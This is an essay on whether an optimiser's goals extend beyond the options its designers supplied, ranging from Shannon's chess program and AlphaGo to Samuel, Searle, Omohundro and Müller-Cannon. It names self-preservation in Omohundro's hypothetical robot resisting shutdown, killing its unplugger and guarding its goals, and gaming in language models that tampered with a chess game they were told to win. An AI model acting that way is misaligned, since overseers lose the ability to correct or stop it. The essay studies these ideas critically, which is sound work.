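# Whether an Optimiser's Goals Are Limited to the Options Its Designers Gave It

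## Goals, search spaces and three kinds of option

An optimisation algorithm, or optimiser, is a procedure that searches a set of candidates for one that scores well on a given measure. Engineers use optimisers to plan delivery routes, shape aircraft wings, play board games and train neural networks. People often attribute goals to these systems, saying that a chess program "wants" to win or that a navigation system "is trying" to find the shortest route. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much such descriptions mean. Some hold that the goal amounts to a preference among the options the designers supplied, or that it belongs to the designers and not to the machine. Others hold that a system can have a goal of its own, which may extend beyond anything its designers had in mind.

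Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as an option. Chess is a useful first example because its options are unusually clear.

### A chess program as an optimiser

The mathematician Claude Shannon set out the basic design of a chess program in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), before any computer could play a full game well. He chose chess partly because the problem is "sharply defined", both in the allowed moves and in the ultimate goal, checkmate. A player in a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which are the candidates. Each one leads to a new position P, which a scoring function f(P) rates with a number. In Shannon's example, a queen counts for 9, a rook for 5, a bishop or knight for 3 and a pawn for 1. The function adds up White's pieces, subtracts Black's, and makes small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement.

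The simplest program plays whichever move leads to the highest-scoring position. A better one also considers the opponent's reply, assuming the opponent will choose whatever lowers the score most. Shannon gave an example where White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the move worth +1. Programmers call this reasoning minimax, and it extends to any number of moves ahead.

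In principle, a chess program could follow every line of play to the end of the game and would then need no estimates. Shannon calculated that this would mean examining about 10¹²⁰ variations, which would take more than 10⁹⁰ years at one per microsecond. The program therefore has to stop early and estimate, so the score it computes, f(P), is no longer the same as its supposed goal of winning. Checkmate enters the formula only because Shannon gave the king a value of 200, more than everything else on the board could add up to. Whether "winning" refers to anything in the program beyond f(P) is part of the dispute.

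Researchers call the measure the objective function or, in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the reward. The set of candidates is the search space, or the action space when the candidates are actions a system can take. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes most optimisation as a variant of one task, in which a function scores each input in a space and the aim is to choose an input that scores highly.

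The way a program searches also affects which options it examines. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the combination of a search function and an evaluation function from the earliest chess programs to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Minimax programs traditionally tried every move, because a harmless-looking move may lead to a strong attack. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, samples some moves and deliberately skips others, so a candidate can belong to the search space without the program ever examining it. Plaat also recalls learning as a student that computers could never do anything new because they are deterministic, and then watching game programs make moves that nobody seemed to have programmed into them.

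Some systems that seem to pursue a goal have no list of candidates. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes processes that try out many explicit possibilities from processes that get only one attempt, such as a heat-seeking missile. The missile follows a single path, so to state what its options were, an observer has to decide what else it could have done, and observers may disagree. Demski counts a chess program as both, because it can try and discard moves during its search but can't take back a move it has played.

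### The training algorithm and the trained system

Shannon wrote his scoring function by hand. Modern systems mostly learn theirs, which introduces a second optimiser with its own search space.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its neural network, which takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The output depends on the network's weights, a large collection of adjustable numbers. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce an error score. The error grows when the network's estimate differs from the actual result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win) and when its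 move probabilities differ from the moves that a look-ahead search favoured. For chess, training ran for 700,000 steps and used 44 million games.

The finished program's weights stay fixed during a match. A tree search, guided by the network, simulates many continuations and plays the move it has visited most often. This search chooses among moves, whereas the training algorithm chose among settings of the weights, each of which is a possible player. DeepMind's engineers defined both sets, but the set of possible players is vast, and almost none of them will ever be inspected by anyone.

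The trained system is the network that training produces, as distinct from the algorithm that selected it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a bottle cap to explain why the distinction matters. A person searched through possible designs for one that keeps water in a bottle, so the cap is the product of optimisation. The cap itself searches for nothing. Many trained networks resemble it in this respect: training selects an image classifier for its low error rate, but the classifier does not, in general, carry out any search when it labels a picture. Another network might run a search of its own, with a measure of its own. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that once training is over, the network's outputs no longer depend on the training objective. They depend on whatever training has left inside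 the network. (AlphaZero is a mixed case, since its engineers wrote the tree search themselves and trained only the network that guides it.)

"The goal of the system" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean the error score that the training algorithm reduced, or something about the trained system that this process selected.

### Intended options, permitted options and reachable effects

The phrase "the options its designers gave it" is ambiguous too, and it can mean at least three things.

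Intended options are the actions the designers had in mind. Permitted options are everything the formal search or action space lets the system output, whether or not anyone foresaw it. In AlphaZero, for example, Silver and colleagues encoded a chess move as a choice among 64 squares from which to pick up a piece and 73 ways of moving it, which makes 4,672 possible outputs. The program sets the probability of any illegal move to zero. In Go there are 362 outputs, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing.

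Even a short list like this allows more than its designers have in mind, because moves combine into games. Shannon estimated that chess has roughly 10⁴³ possible positions. Designers write a rule that generates these positions instead of listing them, and the rule allows much that no one would ask for. For example, a player can shuffle its pieces back and forth for a hundred moves without breaking any rule about how pieces move. Silver and colleagues ended any training game of chess or shogi that passed a maximum length and scored it as a draw.

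Reachable effects are everything the outputs can cause in the physical world. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change and has no fixed set of buttons for acting on it. Designers usually specify a game program as though it were in Alexei's situation, but the computer that runs it is in Emmy's, since it draws power, gives off heat and shows its moves to people who react to them. Systems vary greatly in how far their effects extend. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung treats this as a separate dimension of agency, called efficacy. A video-game AI scores low on it because it acts only on a virtual environment, while a robot that can change its physical surroundings without human help scores high.

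One move by AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, shows how these three kinds of option differ. In March 2016 AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, and won 4–1. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. After the match Google, DeepMind's parent company, put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

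Move 37 was a permitted option because it was a legal play on an empty point, one of the 362 outputs. Whether it was also an intended option depends on how specifically we describe the intention. Nobody at DeepMind had that stone in that position in mind, but the engineers did want moves that people would not have played. They first trained AlphaGo's networks on 30 million moves from human games, until it could predict the human move 57 percent of the time. They then had it play thousands of games against itself because, according to Google's *AlphaGo* announcement, the aim was to beat the best players and "not just mimic them". If we describe the intention as "a strong move that no human would find", move 37 was an intended option.

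Accounts differ on how much the move achieved. Hassabis calls it decisive because the stone turned out to be in the right place about a hundred moves later. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post from the day after the game, cites expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, but says that "in human terms it was a blow". If that is right, the move also affected Lee's composure. AlphaGo could produce this effect even though its search considered only board positions and likely winners, not its opponent's state of mind.

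### Unforeseen means and unspecified ends

An end is what people say a system aims at, and a means is a way of getting it. The same thing can be both. Dung, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, notes that it sometimes helps to describe a chess program as having the goal of capturing the opponent's queen. That may be the most useful description for a few moves, although the capture matters only as a step towards winning.

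AlphaGo's designers built it to win at Go, and it did so by a means they had not foreseen, Move 37. This alone gives no reason to think that AlphaGo had any other goal.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a different possibility with an imaginary maze. Engineers reward a system for reaching doors, and every door in training happens to be red, so the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward. In a maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, the system may go to the blue doors, or it may steer skilfully past them to the red objects. In the second case, it looks as if it has a goal that nobody specified.

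The second outcome requires no new options. The system turns left and right and moves forward exactly as it did in training, using only steps that the designers permitted and would have recognised. A system can pursue an unspecified end entirely through familiar actions, and a highly unfamiliar action can still serve the specified end, so how surprising an output is gives little evidence of whose end it serves.

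### Three readings of the claim

With these distinctions in place, the claim that an optimiser's goals extend no further than its designers' options can mean three different things.

On the weak reading, the system's outputs always lie among its permitted options. This is true by definition, because the permitted options are whatever the system can output. If a program surprises its designers, the space they defined was larger than they thought. The weak reading does not imply that a system will keep to its intended options or that its reachable effects are limited. As the maze shows, it also leaves open which goal the outputs serve.

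The middle reading is about what the goal means: the goal has no content beyond choices among the permitted options. On this reading, "the chess program aims at checkmate" means that it picks certain moves over others, and there is no further fact about what it would favour if it could do something other than move chess pieces. Standard theories of rational choice can encourage this view. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes them as taking the available options as settled in advance and expressing preferences as a ranking of those options. Anyone who treats that ranking as the whole preference holds the middle reading or something close to it.

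A defender of the middle reading still has to say which set limits the goal. Shannon's f(P) gives a score to any arrangement of chess pieces, including arrangements that no move in the current game can reach, so it covers more than the 30 available moves. It doesn't score bribing the opponent, which leaves open whether a goal can cover cases for which nobody has defined a score.

On the strong reading, the goal is not the system's at all, and a chess program aims at checkmate only in the sense that its makers or users do. Google's remark after the Seoul match that AlphaGo "is really a human achievement" is about credit, so it does not endorse this reading. Someone could agree with the remark and still think that AlphaGo had a goal, much as one can credit a coach for a victory without denying that the players were trying to win.

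People often move from one of these readings to another without noticing. The weak reading supports neither of the other two, because a limit on what a system can output does not settle what its goal means or whose goal it is. The middle and strong readings do not imply each other either. If AlphaGo's goal was really DeepMind's, it extended far beyond Go, since Google described the games as a way of developing methods for problems such as climate change and disease diagnosis. Someone who accepts the middle reading can still hold that the goal, though narrow, belongs to the program.

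There are four main positions on these questions. The first is that a program's purposes are its programmer's, and the program has them only through the people who make and use it, as a map has meaning. The second is that the system does have a goal, but the goal doesn't extend beyond the system's frame, the bounded problem within which it looks for solutions. The third comes from Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, a system's goals are whichever ones best predict its behaviour. The fourth is that goals are facts about the system itself, such as what its internal workings search for, regardless of what its designers intended or what observers find it useful to say.

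## The view that a program's purposes are its programmer's

The idea that a machine has only the purposes people give it is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Alan Turing (1950) quoted the first of these remarks to answer it.

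Lovelace claimed that the engine could not anticipate a mathematical truth or do anything people didn't know how to order it to do. An unexpected result is not a counterexample, because she accepted that the engine could return answers people didn't already have. She pointed out in her notes that it could solve a formula nobody had worked through, provided someone knew the series of operations. She even imagined inventing formulas arbitrarily and letting the engine produce results that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she doubted that this would be of much practical use.

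### Turing's reply to Lovelace

Turing, one of the founders of computer science, first argued that Lovelace had lacked evidence. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, which means that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, the Engine could have too, but Lovelace had seen nothing that gave her reason to think so.

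Turing also considered a variant of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him frequently, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought people overlooked this because they assumed that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once.

*Can 'Digital Computers' Be Surprised by Us?* (2017) dismisses such surprises as trivial because they result entirely from the observer's miscalculation. This is a fair defence of Lovelace, since surprise depends on what an observer expected and her claim was about where something comes from. One of Turing's own examples supports this. He had a small program in Manchester that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one, but few people would conclude that this program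 had purposes of its own.

Turing's better answer was learning. He proposed writing a simple "child machine" and teaching it, instead of writing a program to imitate an adult mind. The teaching would rely partly on rewards that make the behaviour leading up to them more likely to recur. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, which makes it a kind of optimisation. He expected the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and he thought this made it strange to say that the machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

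Turing conceded that a learning machine still has basic rules of operation that never change, and that learning alters only lesser rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". The later argument that a program's purposes belong to its programmer depends on the fact that somebody has to write the basic rules.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he attacked the belief that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People inferred from this that a machine must always remain open to human correction, and he thought the inference dangerous. He argued that machines "can and do transcend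 some of the limitations of their designers" (Wiener, 1960).

Wiener's main example was a checkers program from IBM. Like Shannon's design, it scored its options by a weighted list of factors, but it could change the weights. From time to time it stopped to calculate which weights would have best matched the games it had won, then played on with those. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer. Wiener admitted that the list of factors was rigid, but he saw originality in the program's tactics and even in its weights. He concluded that programmers of such machines lose an "effective understanding" of how the machine reaches its conclusions and, because the machine is so much faster than they are, may regain it only after the harm is done.

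Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the core of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", doesn't work by magic and has no will. Except for occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel contradicts Wiener by name in this remark, as quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. He held that the intentions a machine seems to have are either "the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance" or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer".

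Samuel attributed his program's success against him to its memory, accuracy and speed, according to Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964). These let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He had written one routine to remember past positions and their outcomes, and another to improve how the program evaluated positions. He also expected that programs would one day modify their own rules, modify how they modified them, and design more powerful machines. But he insisted that none of this would happen until a person had shown a machine how to proceed.

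### Samuel's argument in steps

Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Unless it malfunctions, a machine does only what its instructions and its inputs determine.
2. People wrote the instructions, including any rules for learning or for changing other rules.
3. A machine has no will, so an intention cannot originate in the machine itself.
4. Any intention it seems to have is therefore either one the programmer specified or one that the programmer's rules derived from a specified one.
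5. An intention derived in this way belongs to the programmer.
6. So every intention a machine seems to have is the programmer's.

Samuel stated the first four steps more or less outright. He left the fifth implicit, and the conclusion depends on it.

He defended the third step by arguing that anyone who rejects it must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Some of his contemporaries accepted something close to the second option. Burck reports that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon considered a person no more and no less determinate than a computer, since genes program people at birth and experience programs them afterwards. On their view, the first two steps are in a sense also true of people, so those steps can't show that a machine lacks a will.

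Samuel also allowed for an "apparent exception", a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of people. Researchers were already building networks whose connections grew stronger after successful responses. But he thought constructing a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He added that people would get closer only by understanding thought better, and that their control would improve with their understanding.

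That reassurance is less convincing now. Modern neural networks descend from those early machines, and engineers normally train them without understanding what the networks have learned, like the ignorant teacher Turing described.

### What "derived" can mean

The fifth step is most convincing for unforeseen means. Suppose Samuel's program gives up a piece to set a trap he had never thought of. He wanted the program to win and wrote rules for finding moves that help, so it is natural to say that the trap serves his purpose. General intentions often cover details that nobody has considered. Someone who organises a raffle intends the prize to go to whoever holds the winning ticket. If ticket 317 wins, its holder gets the prize as the organiser intended, even though the organiser never thought about that ticket. In this sense, a subgoal nobody foresaw can still belong to the programmer.

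Wiener gives an example that is harder for Samuel to answer. The owner of a bottle factory has it programmed for maximum productivity, and a huge stock of unsalable bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Samuel treats what a person intends and what a person specifies as the same thing when he writes of intentions "as specified in advance". The owner intended to have a profitable business but specified maximum productivity, and the subgoal of making yet more bottles derives only from the specification.

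Turing's point about consequences applies here, because a person can give an instruction without foreseeing everything that follows from it, let alone wanting all of it. A defender of Samuel could reply that the unwanted results are the owner's mistake and not a purpose of the machine's. That seems right, but it concedes that the owner never intended those results, so his intention can't be what makes them his.

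The maze that Hubinger and colleagues imagined is an even harder case for this view. A system rewarded for reaching doors ends up steering past them to red objects. Reaching red objects is not a means of reaching doors, so it can't be a subsidiary intention, as setting a trap in checkers is. The engineers' training rule did produce this behaviour, in combination with the mazes they happened to build. If that is enough to make it "derived", the word means only "caused by rules that somebody wrote", and causing something is different from intending it, as when a raffle organiser accidentally knocks over the ticket drum and breaks a window.

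Samuel's argument therefore relies on using "derived" in two senses. If the word means "falling under the programmer's general purpose", the fifth step is plausible but the fourth leaves out cases like the maze. If it means "produced by the programmer's rules", the fourth step covers every case but the fifth is false. The ambiguity matters less for Samuel's checkers program, which judged its moves by a fixed list of factors. Its apparent subgoals plausibly all served the end he had given it.

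### Searle's distinction

The philosopher John Searle offers a way to defend the view without claiming that every apparent goal is the programmer's. Intentionality is the property of being about something or directed at something, as a belief about Paris or a desire for coffee is. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle treats the meaning of words as derived intentionality, which depends on the "intrinsic intentionality of the mind/brain". Jafarov's (2019) study of Searle lists a third category, "as if" intentionality.

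A traveller who wants to catch the 9:15 train has an intrinsic desire. The timetable is also about trains, but only because people wrote it and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A river has no desires, and someone who says it wants to reach the sea is only describing it as if it had one.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the link between the first two categories through conditions of satisfaction. A promise to pay on Friday is satisfied if somebody pays on Friday. For Searle, a speech act like this gets its condition from a corresponding state of the speaker's mind. The same idea applies naturally to an objective function. Shannon's formula for rating chess positions multiplies some numbers by 9 and others by 5. The first set of numbers stands for queens, and a high total counts as good for White, only because Shannon decided so. A grocer could use the same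 arithmetic to price a basket of goods.

An optimiser's goal would then be either derived or as-if. Winning at chess is a derived goal, because people built the program for that purpose. Reaching red objects in the maze is an as-if goal, because nobody gave the system that purpose and, on this view, it has no mind that a purpose could come from. A defender of the first position can therefore hold that all real purposes are human without having to claim that the engineers wanted red objects.

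Critics have challenged both halves of this. Dennett rejects the contrast with people, arguing that human purposes are derived too. The as-if category also groups very different things together, such as the river, which simply runs downhill, and a maze system that takes detours, avoids dead ends and passes up blue doors to reach something red. Someone predicting where the system will go in the next maze needs to tell these apart, and the as-if label doesn't help. Searle could accept that something inside the system steers it towards red objects and deny only that this amounts to wanting them. In that case, part of the disagreement is about how to use the word "goal".

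### Design intentions and inherited meaning

Large language models, which are trained on human writing, have revived the question of what a machine can inherit from people. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, asks whether ChatGPT's sentences are really true or false, or whether people merely read them that way. He concludes that they are true or false because ChatGPT's designers intended to build something that gives true answers to questions, and succeeded.

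Wheeler's examples show how general such an intention can be. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, and their bank sends automated messages addressed to "Samuel". Each message is meant for one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. A working thermostat that displays "70.3 F" states a truth, although it has no intentions. The designer's purpose also sets the standard for error, so a broken thermostat's reading is wrong because people made the device to show the actual temperature.

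A design-intention account of goals could work the same way. A thermostat aims at a temperature because people built it to control heating and somebody set the dial. But Wheeler also holds that an exact duplicate of a language model, created by accident and not trained on anything people wrote, would not state truths. The parallel claim would be that an accidental duplicate of AlphaZero has no goal of winning, although it would choose the same moves and beat the same opponents. On such an account, a goal depends on a system's history, and knowing the goal may tell us nothing about behaviour that we couldn't learn from a duplicate without one.

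Some people who study inherited meaning don't think that designers' intentions can explain all of it. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines the view that language models are a cultural technology, like a printing press, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's text can have only derivative meaning, which it gets from text that people wrote. In the simple case of a photocopy, the words mean what the author's words meant, even if the machine made the copy by accident.

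Lederman and Mahowald argue that even novel sentences, which look like a problem for this view, can inherit meaning. They describe a simple program that replaces the name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The new sentence gets its words and its grammatical structure from different places. Modern models inherit more than grammar, because their output also depends on whether their training text was intelligible. As a rough test, Lederman and Mahowald ask what would happen if the training text were different, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

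They are less confident about new names. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to invent a name for a real historical figure and describe that person. It produced "Marion Starlight" and a life story that fits the French revolutionary Robespierre. No earlier use of that name referred to him, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

The designers' general intention might explain how a program's output can refer to something nobody has thought about. Lederman and Mahowald give the example of a thermometer so precise that it shows a temperature nobody has ever considered. The reading still refers to that temperature because of what the maker intended. They reject this explanation for language models in general. Suppose Team A builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and Team B builds the same model as a chatbot. They argue that it would be odd if only Team B's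 model could produce a meaningful new name.

The corresponding result is much less odd for goals. If an ambulance service and a gang of burglars use identical route planners, it is reasonable to say that one planner is for saving lives and the other is for robbing houses. This is the purpose-based sense of "goal", which covers what people want from a system and what would count as failure. The arguments about meaning apply fairly well to this sense.

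The view that a program's purposes are its programmer's works less well when "purpose" is used to predict what a system will do, which is the word's other main use. The two route planners will suggest the same route between the same two addresses, whatever their programmers' purposes. In the maze example, if the engineers had instead wanted the system to reach red objects, and had rewarded it for doing so in the same mazes, where every red object was a door, the rewards would have been the same. Other things being equal, so would the trained system. By the rough test that Lederman and Mahowald propose for meaning, the system therefore did not inherit "reach a door" rather than "reach something red", because changing what the engineers wanted would not have changed the system.

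### Authorship, responsibility and limits

Samuel makes one claim about who authored a machine's goals and another about who is responsible for what it does. The second seems to have mattered more to him. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) approved of a passage from 1952 in which Wiener had said that machines were dangerous because they were "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not because they had any independent will. Samuel thought this was still valid, and he accused people who shared Wiener's outlook of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

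However, someone can be responsible for a result without being the author of the goal behind it. A dog's owner may have to answer for a bite they didn't want, and the factory owner is responsible for his unsold bottles whether or not we call the surplus his goal. An engineer who wrote a goal can also share responsibility for the results with the company that deployed the system and the people who used it.

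On both of these points Wiener was closer to Samuel than their exchange suggests. He warned people to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want, which assumes that people put it there and that checking it is their job. He disagreed with Samuel mainly about control, because a programmer may choose a goal and be fully responsible for it but still be too slow to stop the machine that pursues it.

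Writing a program's goal, or being responsible for it, does not limit what the goal can cover. Wiener's factory owner authorised "maximum productivity", which had no upper bound and so extended well past any number of bottles he had in mind. The same is true when the system does exactly what its maker wanted. Samuel can be credited with a checkers trap he didn't foresee only because his purpose was general enough to include moves he had never considered, so anyone who credits him with it has already accepted that the goal extends beyond the options he had thought of. The maker of the precise thermometer intended it to show whatever the temperature was. If it can't show some temperature, that is because of how the instrument works, not because its maker didn't think of that temperature.

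## The view that a goal stops at the frame it was given

Samuel denied that a machine has any intentions of its own. Other sceptics accept that a chess program has a goal, at least as a manner of speaking, but they think the goal applies only within the problem its designers gave it. On this view the program aims at checkmate by moving pieces, and it makes no sense to ask what else it would do to win. Much of the debate concerns a thought experiment about a chess machine that fights back when someone tries to unplug it.

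### Omohundro's chess machine

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that AI systems with goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change, even if nobody had designed them to. His best-known example, described in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot. Its utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, rewards winning as many games as possible against good players.

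Omohundro assumes that the robot is rational in the sense used in economics, so it picks the action a with the highest expected utility. To calculate this, it multiplies the utility U of each possible outcome o by that outcome's probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose a roboticist is about to unplug the robot, which would otherwise win another 1,000 games of chess. The robot will block the socket if that has an even chance of working, because it then expects to win 500 games rather than none. If the roboticist keeps trying, the robot has the same reason to kill the roboticist, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. The robot would also play better with more computing power and with money for chess books and tutors, so Omohundro expects it to break into computers and rob banks. It would also resist an attempt to add checkers to its goals,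 since it would then play less chess.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduced the argument to a series of conditionals. If your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when you're turned off, you should try to stay on. Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, but that some adults in his audiences stood up and shouted at him.

The conditional rests on three assumptions. The robot's utility function must cover futures in which the robot is off, and the robot must be able to predict that pulling the plug leads to such a future and have some way of affecting the plug. None of these is true of Shannon's chess program. Being unplugged is not an arrangement of chess pieces, so his formula f(P) gives it no score, and the program has no more reason to avoid it than to seek it.

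### Goals that only make sense inside a search space

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the European-funded research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, turns this into a general objection. Its author doubts that programs have goals at all, much as Samuel did, but is willing to talk as though they do. The post mainly argues that a program's goal has meaning only relative to the search space for which people defined it, so it is "impossible by definition" for a chess program to look for ways of winning outside chess.

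The obvious response is to imagine a program with a larger search space. The author replies that this begs the question, since a program whose options include violence may of course find violent ways to win. Engineers who teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people shouldn't be surprised if it kills its opponent.

This is a fair account of Shannon's formula, but it is less convincing as a general claim because it treats the outcomes that a goal covers and the actions that a system can take as a single set. Designers can give a system a wide goal and a narrow set of actions. Imagine a program that can output only chess moves and is scored on the number of tournament games it wins in a year. Its score goes up if an opponent falls ill and forfeits, so the score covers outcomes that the program cannot bring about. The author has moved from the weak reading, on which a system's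 outputs stay within its permitted options, to the middle reading, on which its goal has no content beyond those options.

The drone also shows why it can be misleading to call the search space of a chess-playing system "the game of chess". That phrase describes what the designers had in mind, which may be narrower than what the system can output. The drone's designers presumably thought of chess and killing as separate jobs, so killing an opponent to win was a permitted option that they never intended. Something similar could happen with a much less alarming machine. A chess robot with an arm sends commands to motors, and the commands that lift a bishop could also knock over the clock. Language models with access to a computer's files have tampered with a chess game that researchers told them to win.

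### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon do not claim that leaving the frame is impossible by definition. They ask what kind of intelligence it would take. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine an argument with two premises:

- Superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
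- More or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis.

People who accept both conclude that AI could cause human extinction, because a machine that nobody can control might want almost anything.

Müller and Cannon think each premise is true when read charitably, but only because "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. General intelligence, the broader kind that people have, also includes thinking about one's goals and sometimes changing them. In their view, a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, while the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence. Such a shift makes an argument invalid, so they try to repair it by using one meaning throughout.

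They first read both premises as about general intelligence. People question their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and then act differently. Someone whose parents raised them to count grains of sand could decide there are better ways to spend a life. A machine that outdid people in nearly every field should be able to do the same, so anyone who thinks it could combine that ability with any goal needs a new argument.

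Müller and Cannon then consider instrumental intelligence, which is already superhuman in game programs such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero. These programs threaten nobody. A chess program has no information about the world beyond its 8 × 8 board, including what the pieces look like and the limits of its own workings. Müller and Cannon call this bounded problem the program's frame, after the "frame problem" in AI, roughly the problem of how a system can tell what is relevant in a given situation.

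People move in and out of frames all the time. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. The adult may also stop playing because something more important has come up. Omohundro's machine does something similar when it switches from chess moves to the electricity supply. Müller and Cannon object that Omohundro describes a merely instrumental intelligence and then has it do something that requires general intelligence.

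They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders and stay alive, a problem that stays much the same throughout. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may even realise that she should lose this battle to win the war. Both are "problem solving", but that description misses the difference between working within one frame and moving among many.

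This leads to their dilemma. If a system can't leave its frame, it is no threat to humanity's existence, although it could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly. If it can leave its frame, its intelligence is broad enough to question its goals, and the orthogonality thesis no longer applies to it.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary and vastly improved AlphaGo, and a list of fourteen thoughts. They say that people who warn about AI treat four of these as accessible to the system: that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it can't win while it is switched off, that its chances improve the more it dominates the world, and that it should kill all humans because that would help too. The other ten are apparently not accessible. These include the thoughts that winning by better play is more honourable than winning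 by bribery, that stabbing someone hurts them and so should be avoided, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, and that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think the line between the two groups looks arbitrary.

They are right about knowledge. A bribe works only if the other player expects to get the money, so a system that can plan one has to understand promises. A system planning to dominate the world needs to know that its victims will suffer and resist. However, several of the ten thoughts combine a fact with a verdict. For example, AlphaGo+++ might find it useful to know that stabbing hurts people, but it could know this without accepting, or caring about, the verdict that stabbing should therefore be avoided.

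### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, bases part of his answer on a similar distinction. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he separates two meanings of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to a system that can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible to one that can also conclude that it is. Anything people can consider is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, but it may not be strongly accessible, because intelligent systems are also good at rejecting falsehoods. For example, a very intelligent machine is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

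One thought on the list is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If utility means games of Go won, this is false for AlphaGo+++. We could define utility by another standard, such as the balance of pleasure over suffering or the number of violations of the Ten Commandments. AlphaGo+++ might then conclude that killing everyone has negative utility and still do it, because its only goal is to win at Go.

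The remaining question is why it wouldn't change what it cares about. Häggström considers Bostrom's example of a machine that aims to maximise the production of paperclips. Suppose something prompts the machine to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for "better", and the only standard it has so far is paperclips. If U is its current goal and V is the proposed one, it will switch only when

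E[U | switch to V] > E[U | keep U]

The machine therefore compares how many paperclips each choice would lead to. Keeping its current goal normally leads to more, because a machine that stops pursuing paperclips is likely to make fewer of them.

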